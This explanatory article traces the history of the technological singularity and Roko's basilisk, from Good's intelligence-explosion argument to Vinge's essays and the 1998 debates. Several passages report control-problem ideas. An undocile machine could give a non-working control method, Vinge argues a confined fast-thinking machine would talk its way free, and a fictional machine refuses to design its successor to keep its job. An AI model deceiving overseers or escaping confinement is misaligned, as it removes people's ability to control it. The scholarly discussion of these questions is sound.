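# The Singularity and Roko's Basilisk: Two Popular Ideas About Self-Improving Superintelligence

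## The two ideas and the terms they use

The technological singularity, or "the singularity" for short, is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to predict or control. In most versions, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI) that designs AI better than people do. It builds an improved system, which builds the next one, and human ability soon no longer determines the rate of progress. Mathematicians and science-fiction authors have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and in 2026 several technology executives said that the singularity had begun.

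Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment that a user named Roko posted in July 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum devoted to rationality and AI. In it, a future superintelligence that is otherwise benevolent punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. The machine could not send a message back to the present, so the threat would work only if people alive today foresaw the punishment and helped in order to escape it. According to the argument, readers are in danger only once they have learned of it. The name comes from the mythical basilisk, whose stare kills.

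These claims are logically separate. Self-improving AI could be possible, even close, and the basilisk argument could still fail, because it also needs a machine with some reason to punish people after the fact, and people who can predict that machine well enough for the threat to reach them. The singularity does not depend on the basilisk argument, but the basilisk argument fails if nobody can ever build a superintelligence. It does not require a sudden or runaway arrival, since a superintelligence built slowly over two centuries would fit as well as one that appeared in a week. Evidence that AI research is speeding up is therefore directly relevant to the singularity but has little effect on the basilisk argument.

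### Superintelligence, self-improvement and explosion

A superintelligence is a system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A chess program can beat every living player, but it isn't a superintelligence because it can do nothing else. A system that matched an average office worker at everything wouldn't qualify either. Some writers also count a machine that thinks much as a person does but a million times faster, completing a year of thought in about half a minute. The definition covers only ability and implies nothing about the system's goals.

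Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems do the next round of improving. The designer therefore gets better with each round. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people supplied most of the ideas, and people do not get much smarter from one generation of machines to the next.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up until machines are far more intelligent than humans. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965, along with "ultraintelligent machine", his name for a superintelligence. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than us at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Whether the process then speeds up depends on some mathematics that also gave us the word "singularity".

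### The word in mathematics and in physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no value or stops behaving well. The standard example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001 but has no value at x = 0, because division by zero is undefined. Mathematicians also count the sharp corner at zero in the V-shaped graph of the absolute value of x, where the function is finite but its graph has no slope. Writers on technology borrowed the first kind, in which a quantity grows without bound near a particular point.

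Physicists use "singularity" for a breakdown in the structure of space and time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), a black hole is a region from which nothing, not even light, can escape, and it typically contains a singularity at its centre. The boundary of the region is the event horizon. People often confuse the horizon with the singularity, which lies further in. A traveller who has crossed the horizon can no more avoid the singularity than she can stop moving forward in time. On the standard definition, the horizon is a feature of spacetime as a whole, so she could not tell from local measurements that she had crossed it.

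Even physicists have no agreed strict definition of a singularity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely accepted candidate is, roughly, that a spacetime is singular if it contains a path of finite length that cannot be extended. Many physicists think singularities are places where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, fails to describe the world, rather than discoveries about the world.

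Later writers borrowed from all of these ideas, sometimes naming one while using another. Those who claim that machine intelligence will grow without limit are using the mathematical sense of "singularity", while those who claim that nobody living before the event can foresee what follows it are describing an event horizon, even if they call it a "singularity".

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

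A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every period. One that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, just over a million after twenty, and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ after a hundred. The values become enormous, but they are finite at every date, however late. The bend where a graph of exponential growth seems to take off suddenly is an effect of the axes, and it moves when the graph is redrawn for a longer or shorter period.

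Now take a quantity x that also starts at 1 but grows at a rate equal to its own square:

dx/dt = x²

The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/x instead of x. The inverse changes at a rate of −(1/x²) × dx/dt, which is −1, so it falls by exactly one unit per year. It starts at 1, and after a time t it is 1 − t. Hence

x = 1/(1 − t)

Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The table sets it beside the quantity that doubles every year.

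| Time t (years) | Doubles every year | Grows at the rate x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | no value |
| 10 | 1,024 | no value |

The difference comes from the time each doubling takes. On the exponential curve, every doubling takes a year. On the hyperbolic curve, the quantity takes half a year to go from 1 to 2, a quarter of a year to go from 2 to 4, an eighth to go from 4 to 8, and so on. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … is exactly 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into one year. After t = 1, the formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population or a stock of machines.

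If the growth rate equals x raised to some power p, the curve becomes infinite at a finite date for every p above 1, not only when p = 2. With p = 1.1 and the same starting value, that date is t = 10 instead of t = 1. At p = 1 the growth is exponential, and below that it is slower still. A modest difference in how strongly the growth rate depends on x can therefore determine whether the curve has a singularity.

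Of the two curves in the table, only the hyperbolic one has a singularity in the strict sense. Popular literature usually cites an exponential trend, such as the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Such a trend can transform an economy, but it has no point at which its value becomes infinite or undefined.

### A singularity that fell due in 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast is about world population, not computers. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve to 24 population estimates spanning some 2,000 years. Their reasoning, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, was that people cooperate and develop technology, so a larger population can support faster growth. The curve went to infinity at 2026.87, and they called their paper "Doomsday: Friday,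 13 November, A.D. 2026". The precise day was a joke. In an interview for Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, pointed out that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the fine print allows an error of five and a half years either way.

In the Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, judged that the curve matches the data from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century extraordinarily well. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) repeated the exercise in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, using figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He also found a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2030, but it fits the data only from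 about 1700 to 2000. For thousands of years before 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential and so slow that the population took about three thousand years to triple. Growth then sped up, and its pace quadrupled around 1700, a change that Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels.

A hyperbolic curve requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising, but according to IBTimes UK, the world population's growth rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, three years after the paper came out. By around 1993 the real population had begun to fall behind the curve. The 1960 formula gives roughly 76 billion people for the middle of 2024, when the United Nations estimate was 8.2 billion. By the spring of 2025 the formula required humanity to double in nine months, the length of a pregnancy. Cohen's margin of error technically keeps the forecast open until 2032, but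 the population cannot grow that fast.

It is harder to predict what will replace the infinity than to predict that something will. Yakovenko's curve peaks at about 8.2 billion people around 2030, while the United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's peak looks low because the UN's estimate for 2024 already reaches it, although he uses World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's. According to the Tiroler Tageszeitung, the economist Javier Birchenall argues in *Science* that the mathematics of 1960 is valid but that it was a mistake to treat a temporary pattern as a universal law.

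The same caution applies to any forecast based on a fitted curve that runs to infinity at a particular date. Real processes meet physical limits first, so the formula must stop applying before that date, but it doesn't show when that will happen or what will come next. Growth can still be large. The human population, for example, grew about fourteenfold between the 1690s and 2023, from 0.58 billion to 8.06 billion.

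A curve that will level off can also look, early on, just like one that will not. The nineteenth-century mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst described population growth by subtracting a term proportional to the square of the population from the exponential equation, to represent exhausted resources. The result is an S-shaped curve that flattens at a ceiling. Yakovenko fits the long acceleration before 1700 with Verhulst's equation but changes the minus sign to a plus, which produces a singularity. While the population is small, the squared term is negligible and the two equations give nearly the same numbers.

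### What this means for machines that improve machines

Suppose that each generation of AI is twice as capable as the one before, on an agreed scale, and that the first generation needs a year to build its successor. If every later generation also needs a year, capability grows exponentially. If each needs half as long as its predecessor, because a better designer works faster, infinitely many generations fit into two years, and the formula has a singularity. If each needs twice as long, because the easy improvements come first, the doublings arrive after 1, 3, 7 and 15 years, and capability grows linearly.

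AI improves AI in every one of these cases, so recursive self-improvement alone does not show that an intelligence explosion will follow. That also depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one quicker or slower. Good's idea does not require infinite growth, only that machines get far ahead of people before limits hold them back. These limits include the time it takes to manufacture chips, the electricity data centres need, and experiments that greater intelligence cannot speed up. Proving that growth must eventually slow therefore does not refute Good's idea.

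Three questions recur in the history of the two ideas. The first is what people mean by "singularity". Since the 1980s they have used the word for runaway self-improvement, for a point past which nobody can predict the future, and for steep but regular progress in technology generally, and evidence for one of these may do little to support another. The second is whether AI systems can take over the work of improving AI, and whether the gains then build on each other or fade. The third, which concerns only the basilisk, is whether a threat from a machine that does not yet exist could give anyone a reason to act. This question belongs to the theory of rational choice, and measurements of AI progress cannot answer it.

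## 1958–1965: von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The word "singularity" entered this subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and pioneer of electronic computing who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

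That sentence is Ulam's paraphrase. He puts no quotation marks around it, although he quotes von Neumann directly in the sentence before. He gives no date for the conversation and leaves it unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". The remark is about technology and ways of life in general. It doesn't mention thinking machines, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata that drew on both computers and the nervous system. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge (1993) credited the word to von Neumann but thought he had normal progress in mind, not superhuman intellect.

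"Essential singularity" has a technical meaning that Ulam and von Neumann both knew. Near an essential singularity, a function of complex numbers behaves far more wildly than 1/x does near zero. Within any distance of that point, however small, it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. That meaning would suit a future nobody can predict anything about, but Ulam may have meant only "fundamental". He used mathematical metaphors freely. On the next page he describes how von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his forecasts, and calls this "a sort of analytic continuation", a way of extending a function beyond its original domain.

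The remark gives no mechanism or date, so nobody can test it. Von Neumann's reputation adds little support. According to Ulam, most of his guesses about the Second World War and the events leading to it were amazingly correct, but after the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, and none did.

### Turing's prediction and Good's early versions

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had laid much of the groundwork for computer science, made a prediction specifically about machines. He gave it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes the central passage. Turing was describing computers that learn and improve their own abilities. Once machine thinking had started, he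 said, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage we should expect the machines to take control.

I. J. Good had worked with Turing on breaking German naval codes during the war, and later at Manchester. In 1951, reviewing a book on calculating machines, he was already looking for the point at which a machine would overtake a person. He thought a machine would probably reach that point if it "could do its own programming", a remark quoted on a page of quotations titled *recursive self-improvement*.

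Good described an intelligence explosion in a lecture for IBM in December 1958. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would then clearly occur, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. He also expected the change to be abrupt, because no mechanical brain would be very useful until it was close to a "critical size". There would be little time between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. He favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because that would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

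Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably match a human baby, and for a small percentage more they could match the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. A note to the essay defines "explosive" development as far faster than any previous development in any science.

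### What the 1965 paper contains

Nearly every later discussion quotes the same paragraph from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963. The paper opens with a much less familiar sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Gizmodo lists it among the ideas that people almost always leave out when they quote Good. He was urging people to build the machine soon, but readers who know only the famous paragraph can easily think he was issuing a warning.

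Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because the machine would be very expensive, he asks what it would be worth, using the economist John Maynard Keynes as his unit. Another economist, C. F. Carter, had put Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more. Good suggests a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or £100 quadrillion, reasoning that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubts that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, for the work.

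Good himself acknowledges an obvious weakness in the calculation, which is that the value could be negative because the human race might become redundant. A gain of that size would justify spending a large amount even if success were very unlikely, but a loss of the same size would be just as strong a reason not to start. The calculation therefore can't settle whether to start until someone estimates how likely each outcome is, and Good gives no such estimate alongside his figure.

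Most of the paper is about how brains store and recall meaning. He built on the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that a concept corresponds to activity in a large group of nerve cells, a "cell assembly". Good added smaller groups, "subassemblies", which can belong to many assemblies and stay active for a while after a thought has passed. On his theory, the meaning of a statement to a particular listener lies in the subassemblies that it leaves active, since these affect what the listener will think next. He also proposed a rough measure of it. For any thought A that might come next,

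meaning = log [ P(A, if told the statement is true) / P(A, if told it is false) ]

Suppose you are eight times as likely to think of a detour after hearing "the bridge is closed" as after hearing that it is open. The statement's score for that thought is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, which is 3, and its denial scores −3. The statement's full meaning is the set of these scores for every possible next thought in every state of mind.

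Good argued that meaning matters to an engineer because it saves space. If each idea can be worded in a hundred ways, a memory that stored wordings would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links to connect two ideas, instead of the single link needed if it stored meanings. He concluded that the machine would have to handle language well, but that its builders would not have to solve every problem about meaning first. An artificial neural network (a web of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells) could learn much as a child does, through reward and punishment. Each connection would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger after successful use, and a small chance of weakening after a period of disuse.

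Good guessed that the network would need millions of units working at the same time, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters. Today's leading AI systems don't use radio links, but they are indeed very large neural networks that learn from experience and are fluent in language.

### The forecast and how it turned out

Good concluded that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did, and the century's best-known success in machine intelligence was a computer's defeat of the world chess champion in 1997.

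A single missed forecast proves little, because an event with a 55% chance fails to happen 45% of the time. In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, Muehlhauser (2016) examined old AI forecasts and collected four of Good's.

| Published | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | In 13 to 30 years (about 1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | Machines that cause an explosive development in science | 1978 |
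| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not by the end of 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1984 to 2004 |

All of these dates have passed, though the 1959 estimate was conditional on people managing it at all within a hundred years. The estimates were all too early, which suggests that he consistently underestimated the difficulty and was not just unlucky.

Many of Good's colleagues were optimistic too. Muehlhauser places the peak of enthusiasm about AI between 1956 and 1973. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Good's forecast was among the boldest because he expected a machine far beyond the human level. By the mid-1970s most researchers had learned to avoid predicting dates.

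The failed forecast suggests that Good misjudged how hard the first machine would be to build. It has little bearing on his famous argument, which concerns what such a machine would do once it existed.

### The argument, step by step

Good needed barely two sentences for it. Written out, with the repetition that he takes for granted, the argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
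2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine could design a better one still, and so on.
5. There would therefore "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The claim that a machine with superb design skills could design a machine better than itself needs a small extra assumption. If the original machine is about the best that people can design, a much better designer should be able to design a better one. This is plausible, though a designer can also be "better" by reaching the same result faster or more cheaply.

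The larger gap lies between endless improvement and an explosion. Suppose that the first machine designs a successor 50% more capable than itself, on some agreed scale. The successor finds the work harder and manages a gain of 25%, the next one manages 12.5%, and the gain goes on halving. Every machine in this series designs a better one, for ever, so everything in the first four lines is true. The total improvement is

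1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125 × 1.0625 × …

which never reaches 2.4. The series has no end, and yet nothing explodes. People would still be far behind, but only because Good defined the first machine as far ahead of them.

Good's argument therefore needs another premise, which he does not state. Each gain must make the next gain at least as easy for the machine that has to make it. The problems may get harder, as long as the machines' design ability improves at least as fast. Every machine in the series can then match the progress of the one before, and if it also works faster, the process accelerates. Good's "unquestionably" is too strong without this premise, because his reasoning is consistent with steady growth or a slow approach to a ceiling as well as an explosion.

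The premise might fail for ordinary reasons. The economist Robin Hanson describes one in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. A complex product has thousands of parts, and a spectacular gain in one usually improves the whole only a little. For years, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every couple of years, but someone writing letters on a new computer noticed only a small difference. Hanson still argues in the same article that another singularity may come soon.

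The effect could be large in machine design. Suppose a new machine takes 90 days to design and 10 to manufacture. If an ultraintelligent designer works a thousand times faster, the design takes about two hours, but the whole job still takes just over ten days. Progress is then about ten times as fast, and even an infinitely clever designer could add almost nothing more until somebody improved the factory. Good could fairly reply that a machine better than us at every intellectual task would redesign the factory too, but progress would then depend on how quickly factories can improve.

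In 1962 Good conceded that machines might never get beyond work that gifted people would find uninspired, in which case the main hope of an explosion would lie in specially bred men and women. But he considered it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. He also wondered whether a brain with too many cells might run into insuperable problems of organisation, like an oversized company. He preferred explanations for the limits of human intelligence that would not apply to machines, such as that a much larger head would make us top-heavy. An editor of the volume added a note after the essay that some scientific problems might resist even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

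Good's reasons for optimism are good evidence that machines could get well past the human level. In the 1965 paper, he answers B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because human brains are easier to produce in the usual way. Good thought that if engineers could build such a machine at all, it was fairly probable that they could make it ultraintelligent for twice the money. He also expected computers to operate perhaps a million times as fast as nerve cells. These reasons concern how far machines could surpass us, and progress could still slow with each improvement even if that distance is great.

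A further objection is that a machine able to design its successor might not want to. Good knew a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses because it would lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. The machine would then have no need to fear being replaced by its successor, but Good's answer still assumes that it wants to improve, or that its owners tell it to.

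Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whose work is also central to the history of the basilisk, later began a long study with Good's paragraph. He recast it as a question about growth rates: how large is the return when a machine reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent? He called this an open problem, and economists and AI researchers have since built growth models to test the premise missing from Good's argument.

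### "Docile enough"

In the most quoted sentence of the 1965 paper, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is an early statement of what researchers now call the control problem, the question of how people can keep a system more capable than themselves acting as they intend.

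Good's condition that the machine be docile applies to his claim that people could stop inventing once they had built it. On his argument, the explosion happens whether or not the machine is docile. But if the machine will not cooperate, people still have to find a way to control it without its help.

This solution is somewhat circular. People would ask the machine how to control it before they knew how, so they would have to trust its answer. A machine that was not docile could give them a method that did not work, and they might be unable to tell. Good's condition therefore requires the designers to have already solved much of the problem by building a machine that is willing to help and honest about how to control it.

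In the 1959 lecture Good wrote that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Muehlhauser lists this as an early case for giving machines human-friendly goals. Such an aim goes further than docility, because a machine that shared it would have no reason to resist. By 1962 Good was also considering rivalry between machines. He wanted there to be only one in the end, under United Nations control, and thought that an American and a Russian machine would presumably decide to join together if they met.

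None of these texts explains how to give a machine an aim or check that it has one. Good seems to have become less hopeful with age. According to his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, he wrote in an unpublished 1998 statement that he suspected an ultraintelligent machine would lead to human extinction.

Good called the process he described an "intelligence explosion", and later writers retroactively applied the term "singularity" to it. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, credits his 1965 paper with originating the concept. The paper does contain a hint of the idea that nobody can see past the event. Good expected the machine to transform society "in an unimaginable way", and he declined to guess on what principles later machines would work. But these were remarks about the consequences. His argument is about machines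 designing better machines, and it doesn't depend on whether we can foresee the results.

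## 1983–2009: how the word came to have three meanings

Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, gave "singularity" its modern use. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he traced the idea to a 1982 scientific panel. It occurred to him there that if people ever built an intelligence equal to their own, things would very soon be different and, because the creative drive would no longer come from us, "in some sense unknowable". The panel was probably part of that year's conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Vinge later recalled that someone in the audience there thought one version of the singularity, in which people and their tools merge into a global organism, had happened centuries ago.

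In January 1983, Vernor Vinge published a piece of about 900 words on the Singularity in the magazine *Omni*. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge describes the piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* reproduces the page.

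The comparison mixes a black hole's event horizon with the singularity at its centre, and Vinge wanted both ideas. He explained in 1998 that he had meant both a limit on prediction and a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one must replace it. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

Vinge's concern in 1983 was partly professional, because a novelist who took the prospect seriously could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. He wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

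Other writers soon used the word more loosely. In a 1989 story in the magazine *Analog*, also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, a character describes the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. The passage credits Vinge (as two people, "Vernor and Vinge") but doesn't mention superhuman minds. By 1994 *Science Fiction Eye* was making fun of enthusiasts, joking that they had an illness that made them dismiss microelectronics as boring and doomed.

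### The 1993 essay

Vinge set out the idea at length for a NASA symposium in Ohio in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* opens with the prediction that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. He described four ways in which this might happen:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
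- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman entity.
- People and computers become so closely linked that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Only one of these routes is AI in the usual sense. Vinge thought "intelligence amplification", his name for improving people with machines, was very likely the easier route, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and studying the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He had hoped this route would also be safer, but he ended up unsure, because amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and humans evolved over millions of years to be competitive in ways a newly designed mind might not be.

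He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human mind but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would live through about 2,700 years in a day. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out after a few weeks of outside time, or more than 50,000 years of its own time. A strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind as well as faster. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". He thought most speculation about superintelligence concerned the weak kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to what would follow.

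Vinge called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", and he objected that the remark Ulam had attributed to von Neumann left it out. Without it, he thought, rapidly improving technology would leave people with a glut of riches that they never properly absorbed. Later in the same essay, he also called the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity. If a machine far more intelligent than humans could improve its successors only slightly, there would be superhumanity without a runaway, and Vinge did not explain whether that would count as the Singularity.

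He argued by analogy that progress would be very fast. Natural selection tests each design in the real world, one generation at a time. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such experiments faster still would bring a change comparable to the rise of humanity among the animals. The analogy makes a jump in speed plausible, but it rests on a single earlier jump. Like Good's argument, it also gives no reason to think that each improvement would make the next one easier.

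Vinge was much less hopeful than Good about control. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed confining such machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge answered that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would eventually devise helpful advice that would also set him free. He thought building strict rules into the machine would fail too, because the rules would make it less capable and competitors would then prefer the dangerous version. He also expected bans to fail, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

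### A window from 2005 to 2030

A friend had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. To avoid doing the same, he gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years in his opening prediction ended in March 2023 with no generally superhuman intelligence, but 2030 has not yet passed.

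Vinge based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so it depends on how much computing a brain does. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another thought that single neurons might compute far more than people assumed, which could leave machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand takes about 20 years and a factor of ten billion about 66, which would put the arrival of the hardware in the late 2050s. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would appear only once their hardware was substantially more powerful than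 a brain.

Unusually for a forecaster, Vinge described what would happen if his prediction was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. The world would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably remember the period as a golden age and as the end of progress.

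In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge added a more precise version, which he jokingly named "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" and did not claim was true. Under this law, the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what computers can do. Vinge would bet on this disappointing outcome if programmers kept specifying systems step by step as "software engineering", but he thought a singularity was more likely if powerful computers came to rely on non-deterministic methods borrowed from biology.

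Events have mostly gone the second way. The speed of individual processors stalled in the mid-2000s, but the main obstacle was heat, not design work, and manufacturers kept raising total performance by running many processors in parallel. The leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from examples, which makes them much closer to Vinge's biological methods than to conventional programs. This counts against the particular failure he described, although progress could still slow for other reasons.

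His positive signs are less useful. Ordinary technical progress could produce all of them, so they would be weak evidence that a runaway was coming. They included automation of higher-level jobs, lasting technological unemployment and a faster spread of ideas. He recalled that when he began writing, a new idea took decades to enter general culture. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

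The essay reached more readers that winter, when the *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version titled *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). In it, Vinge stated outright that a change as great as the first appearance of human beings was about to begin, whereas in the symposium paper he had introduced this as a claim he was arguing for.

### The 1998 exchange on prediction

By 1998 the economist Robin Hanson thought that discussions of the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one claim properly, so he decided to concentrate on Vinge's. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. A two-week open debate followed in September on the e-mail list of the Extropians, a group enthusiastic about using technology to overcome human limits. Hanson had also invited I. J. Good, then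 in his eighties, but Good was not among the thirteen.

The commentators objected most often to Vinge's claim that the future would be unknowable. In an interview that Elon University quotes, he had called the claim "very narrow" compared with the apocalyptic visions in circulation, but also said that things were "completely unknowable" beyond the point at which machines overtook us. Elsewhere he compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people.

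Hanson rejected the comparison with goldfish. He argued that goldfish do not understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans differ from them in kind because we have a general language in which we can state and work out an enormous range of ideas. A creature with such a language may understand a more capable mind slowly and incompletely, but it can still learn something about it. Groups also understand things that no single member does. Hanson therefore thought that the future gets gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point beyond which we can foresee nothing.

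Hal Finney, a programmer, discussed a similar analogy, in which humans are to their successors as insects are to humans, during a debate on the list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so the comparison first has to be put in terms that apply to them. A butterfly has a sort of working model of its surroundings that helps it find flowers and avoid predators. This model treats people as large animals to avoid, which works reasonably well because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches do even better, thriving alongside humans with no idea what they are thinking. Finney concluded that we too might predict a few simple things about far greater minds while knowing almost nothing else about them.

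Finney's argument shows less than it may seem to, because natural selection shaped the insects' responses over many generations of contact with large animals, whereas people would have to predict correctly in advance. But the butterfly example still shows that an enormous gap in intelligence does not rule out all prediction, which is all Finney needed to show.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that prediction does not require certainty. Nobody could be sure who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but anyone following it could give Bill Clinton much better odds than Bob Dole. Physics also sets limits that apply to every mind, such as the apparent impossibility of sending a signal faster than light. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote an influential book on superintelligence, objected that if we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would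 have no reason to try to make it turn out well. He thought that a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, and that those values would help us predict what it did. That exception is important because the dangers Vinge described come from machines whose makers have lost control of them.

A contributor to an earlier thread on the list, under the heading *The Singularity*, observed that nobody in 1798 could have said how 1898 would turn out, and that science-fiction authors are wrong about the future all the time. On this reading, Vinge feared that people would be unable even to imagine the possibilities, which is worse than predicting them wrongly.

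Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and that the strong version of his claim was an intuition. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found a more moderate picture increasingly plausible. In this picture, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but it would draw on extraordinarily good intuitions supplied by a vast amount of processing outside its awareness. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than before.

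Vinge kept the word "singularity". Some participants preferred "horizon", arguing that as people became more intelligent, they would see further and the limit would recede. Vinge replied that this assumes the same people would still be there to see it. He pointed out that an early embryo becomes a child, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had merely moved on to better things.

### The dispute moves to timing

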